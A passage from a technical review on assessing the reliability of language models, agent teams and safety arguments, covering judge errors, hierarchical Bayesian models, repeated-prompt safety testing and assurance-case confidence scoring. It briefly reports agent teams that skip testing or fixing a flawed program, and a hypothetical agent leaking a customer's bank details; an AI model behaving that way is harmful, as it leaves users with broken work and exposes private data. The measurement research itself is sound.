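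Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents had an average advantage of 24 points, which fell to 4 after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The language model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

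Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap. The most effective approach was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. With both measures, the teams came close to the single agents or beat them in almost every case, though Opus 4.6 was still 8 points behind on the recommender. The study tested only Anthropic's Claude models, so the results may differ for others.

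A fault tree for such a team would need failure rates measured while the agents work together. Changing who is responsible for safety can alter those rates, even if every agent still runs on the same model.

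## Can the reliability of language models and agents be measured this way?

A language model's failure probability is defined in the same way as the warehouse detector's, but a team has to make more decisions before it can count failures. The tasks are open-ended, an answer can be partly right, and the same request may succeed once and fail the next time.

### What counts as a demand and a failure

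A demand on a language model could be a single reply or a whole conversation about a disputed bill. Zhao notes that the assessor has to decide where a conversation begins and ends, and how to count conversations that the customer abandons or the model passes on to a person. Wrong advice about a debt is a more serious failure than an awkward phrase, so the assessor also has to decide how bad an answer must be to count as a failure.

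How refusals are counted can also change the result. Zhao cites a study of three model families by Zhou and colleagues, in which models trained to follow instructions were right more often than models without that training. They also avoided fewer questions and more often gave plausible but wrong answers. These models are therefore more reliable if avoided questions count as failures, but may be less reliable if only wrong answers count.

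People also phrase the same request in different ways. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues, in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an early open model, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Zhao therefore adds a second distribution to the operational profile. P(d) is the probability of demand d, and K(x | d) is the probability that a user expresses it as input x. Because the output is partly random, F(x) is now the probability of failure on x instead of simply 0 or 1:

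$$\text{pfd} = \sum_d P(d) \sum_x K(x \mid d)\,F(x)$$

For example, a team might test only well-formed questions and find a failure rate of 2%. If 30% of customers write in fragments, and the model fails on 10% of those, the failure rate in use is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%, or 4.4%.

### Judges that err

Reading thousands of free-form answers is slow, so teams often have another language model judge them. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses an experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues that shows how unreliable such a judge can be. GPT-4 wrote plans for rearranging blocks and then judged whether plans were valid. A conventional program that checks every step provided the correct verdicts. Of 100 plans, 45 were invalid, and GPT-4 accepted 38 of those. It rejected only one of the 55 valid plans.

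This judge rejected 8 plans in total, so a team relying on it would have reported a failure rate of 8% instead of 45%. The formula for correcting an inaccurate oracle helps little here, because the result depends so heavily on the judge's error rate. GPT-4 missed 84% of the invalid plans. If the team believed the miss rate was 80%, the formula would give a corrected failure rate of 34%, and with a miss rate of 90% it would give 76%.

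GPT-4 is an old model, and newer judges may do much better, but a team still has to measure their errors on the task at hand. Zhao lists known biases of model judges, including a preference for longer answers and for their own. Agreement between several judges does not rule out a shared bias, so Zhao proposes having experts check a sample of cases from each important group of demands. Experts can also make mistakes. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people overlooked some wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions.

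The experiment with the blocks also shows why a team should record the model's output before anything else acts on it. Of GPT-4's 100 plans, 40 were valid at the first attempt, and 88 were valid after the conventional program checked them and returned the invalid ones for revision. The 88% describes the model and the checker together, so it would not apply to a task without such a checker.

### A model with several levels

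Once each answer has been judged, the results from very different tasks still have to be combined. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues developed a statistical model for this, HIP-LLM, in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025; published in a journal in 2026). HIP-LLM divides tasks into broad domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python programming.

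The calculation starts with the subdomains. If the language model gets C of N tasks right, C follows the binomial distribution with an unknown success probability θ. Each subdomain's θ has a Beta prior, which it shares with the other subdomains in its domain:

$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}\big(\mu\nu,\ (1-\mu)\nu\big)$$

Here μ is the average success probability in the domain, and ν describes how closely the subdomains cluster around it. For given values of μ and ν, the estimate for a subdomain is

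$$\frac{C + \mu\nu}{N + \nu}$$

Statisticians call this partial pooling, because the estimate for a subdomain with few tests draws partly on results from the others. If μ = 0.85 and ν = 50, a subdomain with 5 right answers out of 10 gets an estimate of 47.5/60, or 79%, while one with 500 out of 1,000 gets 542.5/1,050, or 52%. HIP-LLM itself estimates μ and ν from all the results in the domain. Domains remain separate, so a failure in coding does not change the estimate for reading.

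Next, the assessor expresses prior beliefs as a Beta(a, b) distribution for the average μ and a Gamma(c, d) distribution for ν. The assessor gives a range for each of a, b, c and d rather than a single value. A program repeats the inference for many combinations of values, 160 per domain in the experiments, and reports the lowest and highest results.

These ranges are easy to get wrong. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe an assessor who expects a success rate of 80% to 90%, and they translate this into ranges of 8 to 18 for a and 2 to 4 for b. The prior mean is a/(a + b), so these ranges allow a mean as low as 67% (a = 8, b = 4), which is below what the assessor expects.

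The program then weights the subdomains by their share of use, Ω, to get a success probability for each domain, and weights the domains by their share of use, W:

$$p_i = \sum_j \Omega_{ij}\,\theta_{ij} \qquad\qquad p = \sum_i W_i\, p_i$$

Finally, if tasks are independent, the probability of completing the next n tasks without a failure is

$$R(n) = p^{\,n}$$

Since p is uncertain, the program averages pⁿ over the distribution of p. It repeats this for every combination of priors, which gives a range for the probability of failure-free operation.

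In a simulation with 1,900 tests and a known true reliability of 58.6%, the median estimates ranged from 57.1% to 57.5%, depending on the prior. The widest 90% interval ran from 55.3% to 59.4%. A plain Beta model with one vague prior gave nearly the same result, with a median of 57.3% and an interval from 55.5% to 59.2%. Using a set of priors would matter more with a few dozen tests. A larger simulation, with 19,000 tests, can't be used for comparison because two of the three printed ranges for the median lie entirely below their own 90% intervals, which is impossible.

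### What a different mix of tasks does

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied the method to four language models and four public test sets, two on programming and two on reading. One reading set, BoolQ, has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the other, RACE-H, has multiple-choice questions from high-school reading exams. GPT-4o got 90.9% of the BoolQ questions right but only 55.2% of the RACE-H questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90.0% and 84.0% right, respectively.

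The table shows what these accuracies imply for three mixes of the two kinds of question, assuming that the accuracies are exact and the tasks are independent.

| Share of exam questions | GPT-4o: next task right | GPT-4o: next ten all right | Sonnet 4.5: next task right | Sonnet 4.5: next ten all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 26% | 89.4% | 33% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 4% | 86.9% | 25% |
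| 90% | 58.8% | 0.5% | 84.6% | 19% |

With GPT-4o, a user who asks mostly exam questions would see more than three times as many failures as one who asks mostly yes-or-no questions. The mix of questions matters much less with Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o would be the better choice only if exam questions made up less than 3% of the tasks. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and it is now several generations old, so these figures illustrate the calculation, not the abilities of current models.

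GPT-4o's results also show a risk of partial pooling. If the team had tested it on thousands of yes-or-no questions and only ten exam questions, pooling would have pulled the exam estimate up towards the yes-or-no score, which was a poor guide to exam performance.

The plotted curves for all four tasks together are inconsistent with the printed accuracies. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe GPT-4o as a close second to Sonnet 4.5, but their printed accuracies and weights give 68% for GPT-4o, compared with 81% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, and 80% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

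### Error bars for benchmark scores

Other researchers had already applied statistical inference to evaluating language models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller, of the AI company Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger population of possible questions, so that a score can be given a confidence interval. For example, if a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, the 95% interval is about 88% to 92%. Miller widens the interval when questions come in related groups, such as several about the same passage, and calculates how many questions are needed to compare models.

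He also recommends comparing two models question by question. Suppose one model gets 90% of 1,000 questions right and another gets 92%. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.5 to 4.5 percentage points, so the second model might not be better. If both models answered the same questions, and one was right and the other wrong on only 60 of them, the interval would run from 0.5 to 3.5 points.

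*HiBayES*, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, groups tasks into domains and subdomains and uses partial pooling, as HIP-LLM does. It starts from a single vague prior and infers a probability distribution for the success rate at each level.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that both earlier methods leave the operational profile implicit and assume that the benchmark represents real use. Neither allows for informative prior knowledge, and both estimate the chance of failure on one task, not over a series of future tasks. The last omission is easy to fix if tasks are independent, because raising Miller's lower confidence limit to the tenth power gives a limit for ten tasks in a row. A team could also apply Miller's error bars to each subdomain and weight the results.

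The operational profile is harder to supply. HIP-LLM allows for one, but the researchers had no records of real use, so they set its weights in proportion to the size of each test set. Those sizes reflect how many questions somebody collected, not how often users ask such questions.

### Reliability for a particular group of users

Zhao concludes that reliability is a property of a language model and its users together. The failure rate depends on the mix of tasks, as it did for the detector in two warehouses, and on how people word their requests. Users may also need different things from an answer, and no specification defines what counts as a failure for everyone. A reliability figure for the model alone is therefore incomplete.

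A weighted average always lies between the accuracies of the best and worst subdomains. A provider that knows nothing about a customer's mix of the two reading tasks can therefore promise at most the lower of the two accuracies, which is 55.2% for GPT-4o and 84.0% for Sonnet 4.5.

Zhao's invented customer-support service shows what a testable claim would look like. The service reads a customer's account summary and the company's policies, answers questions about bills, and can recommend passing the case to a person, but it cannot change accounts. The claim concerns one billing dispute, handled by a fixed version of the service, for customers with a stated operational profile. A serious failure is materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details, or a false report that the dispute is resolved. In the example, the upper confidence bound was 2.9%, above the 2.5% limit for acceptance.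 Any acceptance is valid only for a stated period and as long as nothing important changes.

Twelve serious failures in about 670 independent conversations would produce this bound of 2.9%. At the same failure rate of 1.8%, the company would need roughly 1,450 conversations to bring the bound below 2.5%. Both calculations hold only if the judge detects every serious failure. If it misses one in five, the bound from the 670 conversations rises to 3.6%.

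The claim is specific enough that evidence could count against it, unlike a benchmark score alone. But Zhao presents a research programme, not a working method. A working method would have to account for a changing operational profile, an imperfect judge, variations in wording and dependence between conversations in a single bound, and nobody has yet validated the whole procedure on a real service. Small groups of users may provide too little data to estimate all of these. Zhao accepts that the result may then be a very cautious bound, or a finding that the evidence does not support the claim.

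### Asking the same question again

Most benchmarks ask a model each question once or a few times, which is too few to find a prompt that fails only occasionally. A prompt with a 2% failure rate has a 94% chance of passing three tries, but only a 13% chance of passing 100.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark, using five prompts from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and weapons. Each model answered every prompt three times and then, in a separate run, 100 times. Both runs used temperature zero, a setting that makes the output as predictable as possible. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

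After three tries per prompt, two of the models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3N E4B, looked almost equally safe, with scores of 0.989 and 0.978. After 100 tries, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that testing with few repetitions can hide important differences between models.

The two runs must have differed in more than the number of tries, perhaps in the scoring. Averaged over the same prompts, three tries give the same expected score as 100, only with more random variation. Applying the benchmark's scoring rule to Gemma's answers in the longer run gives about 0.88, which is too far below 0.978 for chance to be a plausible explanation.

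The comparison also depends heavily on the definition of failure:

| What counts as a failure | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma 3N E4B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 1.3% | 5.4% | 4.2 |
| Also answers that do not clearly refuse | 1.7% | 19.5% | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent text | 7.8% | 19.5% | 2.5 |

Most of Gemma's failures were answers without an explicit refusal. The judge's instructions count such an answer as a failure even if it is harmless, for example when it redirects the user to an ethical alternative. Broadwater checked 100 of the 72,620 verdicts by hand and recommends checking such borderline cases more closely.

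Repeating the same prompts more times also provides no evidence about other prompts. Each model gave 9,000 answers, but to only 90 prompts. If some prompts nearly always fail and the rest nearly always pass, then as an estimate for prompts of this kind, Gemma's 19.5% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With 9,000 independent prompts, the standard error would be 0.4 points.

Broadwater translates the 19.5% failure rate into about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries. That estimate applies only to a service where every query resembles these prompts. If one query in 1,000 does, the expected number is about 20 failures per 100,000.

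In Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' experiments, repetition made much less difference. Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% of 257 Python tasks on the first attempt and 49.4% in at least one of three attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 47.1% chance of success, three attempts would have solved 85%. Most failures were therefore tied to particular tasks, and few were due to randomness in the model's output.

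Current models make few mistakes on easy questions, but those mistakes add up over several tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, and they solved every family at least once in four tries. Their average score fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

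Much of this drop follows from requiring several successes without a failure. If the stricter score requires four successes in a row and errors are independent, a model that succeeds on 96% of single tries would score 85%, and one that succeeds on 98% would score 92%. A user who needs four right answers in a row would fail to get them from the first model about one time in seven, even though it looks nearly perfect on single tries.

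This test set, like other difficult ones, is better at finding weaknesses than at predicting failures in ordinary use. The researchers chose prompts partly because a failure on them would be surprising. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who uses a model only for text could see a very different failure rate. To measure reliability on text tasks where failures are much rarer, a team would need the reweighted sampling that Kim and colleagues used.

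### Memory and tools

Almost all of these calculations treat tasks as independent. This is reasonable if every task starts in a new session, but many people work with a model in one long conversation, where an early mistake can affect the tasks that follow. An agent may also keep notes between sessions and change files or accounts that it later relies on.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict HIP-LLM to tasks that start without memory of earlier ones, but they also tried to test how much memory matters. They asked a model 300 yes-or-no questions in one continuous session, in which the stored conversation grew to about 200 kilobytes. They then recalculated the reliability after raising the accuracy on these questions from 91.5% to 94.0% and 94.5%. The estimates changed smoothly, but the recalculation tested only the effect of a different average accuracy and ignored the way dependence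 between answers makes failures cluster.

A more direct approach is to model the clustering. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) adds a hidden state to the hierarchical model. At each task the conversation is in one of a few states, each with its own success probabilities. After each task it stays in that state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities. The program infers the state from the pattern of successes and failures. In experiments with models from Anthropic and OpenAI on four data sets, the researchers found that ignoring dependence between tasks can make a reliability estimate look more certain than it is.

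Suppose a conversation with a language model can be in one of two states, a good state in which the model succeeds on 99% of tasks and a confused state in which it succeeds on 50%. After each task, a conversation in the good state has a 2% chance of becoming confused, and a confused one has an 18% chance of recovering. In the long run, a tenth of the tasks fall in the confused state, and the average success rate is 94.1%. Because the failures cluster, 1,000 tasks from one long conversation give an estimate of that average only about as precise as 243 independent tasks would.

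Clustering also makes a short run of successes more likely in this example. If tasks were independent, a success rate of 94.1% would give a 54% chance of ten successes in a row. The actual chance in the example is 72%, because the failures are concentrated in fewer stretches of the conversation. An assessor who assumed independence would therefore be too pessimistic about short runs here, while also being too confident about the average success rate.

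The hidden-state model also makes strong simplifications. The researchers built the sessions from separate benchmark questions, so a wrong answer did not become the basis for the next task, as it might in a real project. In the model, the chance of moving to a worse state stays the same as the conversation gets longer. Each domain also has its own hidden state, so a worse state in coding has no effect on a reading task in the same session.

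Another solution is to treat the whole session as one demand. If 50 sessions of 20 tasks each contain no failure, the zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the probability that a session contains a failure. Treating the 1,000 tasks as independent would give a bound of 0.3% per task, which also comes to 5.8% over 20 tasks. So when all the tests pass, the team gets the same bound for sessions without having to assume that tasks within a session are independent. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues object that a single verdict per session hides how performance changes during the session.

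The sessions must still be independent. They may not be if an agent keeps its memory between sessions, or if all the sessions use the same search tool while it is faulty. Researchers have developed versions of conservative Bayesian inference whose bounds hold even when tests depend on each other. These bounds require an assumption about how strong the dependence could be, and they are weaker than the bounds for independent tests.

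For agents, Zhao suggests treating a complete mission as the demand, with rules for when it ends and what the team resets afterwards. The operational profile would then have to include the state of the agent's surroundings, its tools and permissions, and how often people intervene. The oracle would have to check intermediate steps as well as the result. For example, an agent has failed if it sends a customer's bank details to a stranger before paying the correct refund. Zhao leaves agents outside the proposed programme for now, partly because testing them is expensive and hard to reproduce, and because success in a simulated environment may not carry over to real accounts and tools.

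## How is test evidence combined with other evidence?

Besides a miss rate, the warehouse team now has a design review, a proof that the braking code meets its specification, a check of the training data and records of how the engineers worked. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence in AI safety cases into seven families. Test results belong to the empirical family and the proof to formal methods. The other five cover expert judgement, comparisons with other systems, explanations of how a model works inside, results from simulations and similar models, and data from operation.

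A design review does not produce a count of demands, so the team cannot include it in the binomial calculation. The team can instead judge how confident people should be in a claim given all the evidence, and express that confidence as a number. Alternatively, it can convert every measurement into a score between 0 and 1 and combine the scores. The results of the two methods look alike, but a combined score is not a degree of confidence in a claim.

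### One claim and two items of evidence

Suppose the team claims that the detector misses fewer than 2% of obstacles in its warehouse. The first piece of evidence is a test campaign, which passes if the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is below 2%. The reweighted tests gave a bound of about 1.5%, so the campaign passed. The second is an audit, in which an outsider checks the test scenes for wrong labels and missing conditions, such as wet floors.

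A Bayesian network for this argument has four variables: whether the claim is true, whether the test data are sound, whether the test passed and whether the audit passed. The test result depends on both the claim and the data. The audit result depends only on the data. The team also needs probabilities, which are invented here:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The claim is true, before any evidence | 70% |
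| The test data are sound, before any evidence | 80% |
| The test passes, if the data are sound and the claim is true | 90% |
| The test passes, if the data are sound and the claim is false | 5% |
| The test passes, if the data are unsound | 60% |
| The audit passes, if the data are sound | 90% |
| The audit passes, if the data are unsound | 20% |

The 5% comes from the definition of a 95% bound, and the other values are judgements. Before the audit, the test has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 of passing if the claim is true, and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.16 if it is false. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence in the claim after a pass:

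$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{test passed}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.84}{0.7 \times 0.84 + 0.3 \times 0.16} \approx 0.92$$

If the audit also passes, the probability that the data are sound rises from 80% to 95%, and confidence in the claim rises to 96%. If the audit fails, confidence falls to 80%. Without the test, confidence would stay at 70% whatever the audit's result, because good test data provide no information about a detector that nobody has run on them.

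A diagram of the assurance case would probably show the test and the audit side by side under the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, point out that such diagrams do not show how items of evidence depend on each other. Software therefore cannot derive the network of dependencies from the diagram, and a person has to work it out.

The result also depends on the starting value. A team that starts by giving the claim only a 50% chance ends at 92% instead of 96%. The starting value does not affect the strength of the evidence. A passed test is 5.3 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. This ratio rises to 11 if the audit passes and drops to 1.7 if it fails. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such measures for checking whether evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one.

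### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A probability of 70% may rest on a great deal of evidence or on none. Subjective logic, a method of reasoning that Audun Jøsang developed, keeps these cases apart. It describes an opinion about a claim by three numbers, for belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to one. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability that the claim would have without any evidence. It determines how much of the uncertainty counts in the claim's favour:

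$$b + d + u = 1 \qquad\qquad P(\text{claim}) = b + a\,u$$

Suppose that, if the data are sound, the test justifies a belief of 0.92 in the team's claim, a disbelief of 0.02 and an uncertainty of 0.06. With a base rate of 0.7, the probability that the claim is true is then 0.92 + 0.7 × 0.06, or about 96%. The opinion from the audit is a belief of 0.90 that the data are sound, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.05.

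An operation called trust discounting combines the two. It multiplies the test's belief and disbelief by the belief in the data, and assigns everything else to uncertainty:

$$b = 0.90 \times 0.92 = 0.828 \qquad d = 0.90 \times 0.02 = 0.018 \qquad u = 1 - 0.828 - 0.018 = 0.154$$

The probability is now about 94%. If the audit had gone badly and left a belief of only 0.20 in the data, the claim would have a belief of 0.184, a disbelief of 0.004 and an uncertainty of 0.812. Its probability would still be 75%, but the team could see from the high uncertainty that most of this comes from the base rate.

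Subjective logic has many such operations, and the choice between them matters. Cumulative fusion is meant for independent sources that observe the same thing. It is wrong for combining the test and the audit, because the auditor never observed the detector. The calculation would still give a result, with a belief of 0.93 and an uncertainty of 0.03, whereas discounting gives 0.83 and 0.15.

Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems have applied subjective logic to machine learning. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) note that a performance figure depends on the quality of the test data, which in turn depends on how well engineers understand the task and the surroundings. They used trust discounting to carry doubts about one level over to the next, with traffic sign recognition as the example. According to Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics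 as indicator for AI safety*, the measured recall, the share of actual cases that the model found, was 98%. The cautious estimate was 96% and fell to about 95% once the researchers included evidence on calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Later that year, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, noted that it is often unclear how a metric relates to a safety requirement, what value the metric should reach, and how much confidence a result justifies. They form opinions about the properties of a learned function and about the evidence for those properties, then combine these opinions to judge whether the function meets its requirement. In 2025 the Fraunhofer group added operations for handling objections to a claim. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based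 method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, extended the approach to data from operation.

The 2026 paper starts from a detector for traffic cones that found 2,334 cones in its tests and missed 106. With r successes and s failures, the standard conversion is

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2} \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2} \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

This gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001, which the researchers attach to a claim about the model's performance. They then use judgement to decide how much uncertainty to add for doubts about the data set.

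The conversion has a weakness as a test of a requirement because a belief of 0.956 describes how often the detector finds a cone, not how likely the detector is to meet the requirement. The counts make it practically certain that the detector finds more than 90% but fewer than 99% of such cones. A claim that it finds more than 90% therefore deserves a belief near one, and a claim that it finds more than 99% deserves a belief near zero, but the formulas give 0.956 for both. A team can avoid this by using the Beta distribution that corresponds to the counts to calculate the probability that the success rate exceeds its target.

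### Counterexamples from NASA

Methods for scoring confidence are much older than this work. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of them. Five used Bayesian networks, one used weighted averages, and six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches, including Jøsang's measures of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Dempster–Shafer theory can assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them.

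Most of the twelve proposed methods came with a single worked example that gave a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results remained plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the methods. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was not suited to variation.

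For one counterexample, Graydon and Holloway expanded a proposer's example from two hazards to 21. Formal proofs show that engineers have eliminated 20 of them, and the method gives the safety claim a score of 0.801. They then assumed that one proof was almost worthless and lowered its score from 0.80 to 0.05, but the score for the safety claim fell only to 0.765. A reader who saw only that score would have no reason to suspect an uncontrolled hazard.

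They then described 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the strength of the evidence, and the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079. How hazards are divided is partly arbitrary, so it should not affect the score this much.

Another method used a Bayesian network to calculate confidence that a system is safe, based on the argument that engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. Reducing confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered the calculated confidence in safety only from 89.996% to 86.404%. A third method treated the frequency and severity of failures separately, ignoring whether the frequent failures were the severe ones. As a result, it could not distinguish two systems whose risks differed by a factor of about a million.

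There was little other evidence that the methods worked. In one study, 31 master's students judged short arguments, and one method's results differed from their judgements by about one step on a five-step scale. The researchers had used the same students' answers to set the method's parameters, and a student's repeated judgements varied by almost as much. In another study, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a method would make assessments more accurate, but they had only seen a presentation of it.

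Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on these methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service until there is strong, direct evidence for them. They suggested checking whether different analysts give the same argument similar scores, whether acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Passing the first check is necessary but not sufficient, since a method that always gave "medium confidence" would pass it.

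### Soundness before numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this criticism. In Assurance 2.0, their approach to assurance cases, reviewers calculate confidence only after two other checks. They first check that the argument is logically sound, meaning that the claim follows if its subclaims are true. They also look for defeaters, specific reasons to doubt the argument. One defeater for the warehouse team's claim would be that all the night scenes show dry floors. The team has to resolve each defeater or show that the remaining risk is negligible. The aim is an argument so well supported that no credible new information would change the verdict.

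Bloomfield and Rushby then calculate confidence step by step, from the evidence up to the main claim. They had earlier used one formula for every step but now choose it according to how the subclaims relate to each other. For three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, the choice has a large effect:

| Relation between the subclaims | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All must be true, and their doubts may add up | at least 55% |
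| All must be true, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the risk | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, and they may overlap completely | at least 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim, and their doubts are independent | 99.7% |

One example comes from Barrett and colleagues' study of safety cases for advanced AI. The claim is that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This requires detecting a new kind of cyberattack within a day, updating the safety case within five days and switching the system off within one more. The confidences in these steps are 48%, 81% and 56% respectively. Each step depends on the one before, so all three must succeed. Multiplying the confidences gives about 22% for the whole claim, whereas averaging them would give 62%.

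In another example, a team wants to show that a program contains no unreachable code (leftover code that should never run). Testing makes the team 95% confident of this, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, makes them 90% confident. If the doubts are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. But the team is only 90% sure that the two methods are independent and sufficient together, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get just under 90%.

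That is less than the 95% from testing alone, so adding the static analysis seems to have weakened the case. But the multiplication assumes zero confidence if the two methods are dependent, even though the test results would still be valid. If dependence is the only concern, confidence is at least 95% even when the methods overlap completely, so the total is at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

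### What defenders of the numbers reply

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their method removes the NASA counterexamples because reviewers must accept each subclaim as true before anyone calculates a score. Reviewers would never accept a subclaim with an almost worthless proof, so the argument would fail at that step. For the incomplete list of hazards, their formula multiplies confidence that the engineers eliminated the listed hazards by confidence in the list. If the first is 90%, the result is 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 76.5% when it is 85%.

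This works for extreme cases but can miss milder ones. Suppose reviewers accept 21 subclaims about separate, equally weighted hazards, with 99% confidence in 20 of them and 70% in the last. The average is 97.6%, which barely reflects the weak subclaim. Multiplying the confidences gives 57%, and subtracting the total doubt from 100% gives 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation as the usual method, but they suggest both as extra checks because they are sensitive to a weak subclaim.

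Bloomfield and Rushby also reply to the objection that dividing hazards can inflate the average confidence. Two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten, each again at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because the smaller subclaims would rest on less evidence and deserve less confidence. A simpler remedy is to let the ten parts share the weight of the original subclaim, which keeps the average at 72.5% however finely the team divides that subclaim.

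Herd and Burton cite another defence, Jøsang's argument that Dempster–Shafer theory gives strange results when people apply its combination rule to situations it does not fit. The difference between fusion and discounting in the warehouse example supports this. Graydon and Holloway anticipated this kind of reply, so they reused the rules and weights from the proposers' own examples. If a method's inventors cannot reliably show which rule applies, safety engineers working to deadlines probably cannot either.

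Numbers can help because words can hide disagreement. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also acknowledge that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on unjustified risk figures while engineers had serious doubts about the shuttle's seals. They see numbers as most useful for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence is worth its cost, particularly when less dangerous parts of a system need less assurance.

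Numbers can also show how much a small doubt matters. If R is the risk when the argument is right, R′ the risk when it is wrong, and c the confidence in the argument, the overall risk is

$$c\,R + (1-c)\,R'$$

Suppose a team is 96% confident in its argument that a system fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, and would expect it to fail on 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. The overall probability of failure on a demand is 0.96 × 0.0001 + 0.04 × 0.01, or about 1 in 2,000. About four fifths of that comes from the 4% chance that the argument is wrong, so improving the system would help less than strengthening the argument.

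Bloomfield and Rushby defend their method with reasoning and examples. They do not report the kind of experiment Graydon and Holloway asked for, and they note that few practitioners in earlier surveys and interviews were enthusiastic about quantitative methods.

### One score from many metrics

A confidence score concerns one claim, such as a limit on the miss rate. A buyer may also care how the component performs on blurred images, whether it detects inputs it cannot handle, and how fast it runs. Confiance.ai, a French research programme whose members include Thales and Valeo, developed a method for combining such qualities into a single score. Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues describe it in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (2023) as a form of multi-criteria decision aiding, a family of techniques for comparing options on several criteria.

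The assessors break trustworthiness down into a tree of attributes. *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* (Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka et al., 2024) lists six main branches: data quality, dependability, operability, robustness, explainability and human control. The assessors then choose an indicator for each attribute at the end of a branch. For data completeness, for example, this can be the share of items that are not missing. An evaluation protocol specifies the data and procedure used to measure each indicator. Because the resulting values have different units, the assessors convert them to a common scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the component fully satisfies the criterion. Finally, they combine the scores with an aggregation function.

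Confiance.ai used this method in a challenge for AI-based components that inspect photographs of welds. A component can judge a weld good or defective, or answer "unknown". The challenge's *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, last updated in July 2025, assigns a cost of 3,000 to passing a defective weld and 30 to rejecting a good one. Answering "unknown" costs 41 for a defective weld and 20 for a good one. With these costs, a component should pass a weld only if the probability of a defect is below about 0.7%.

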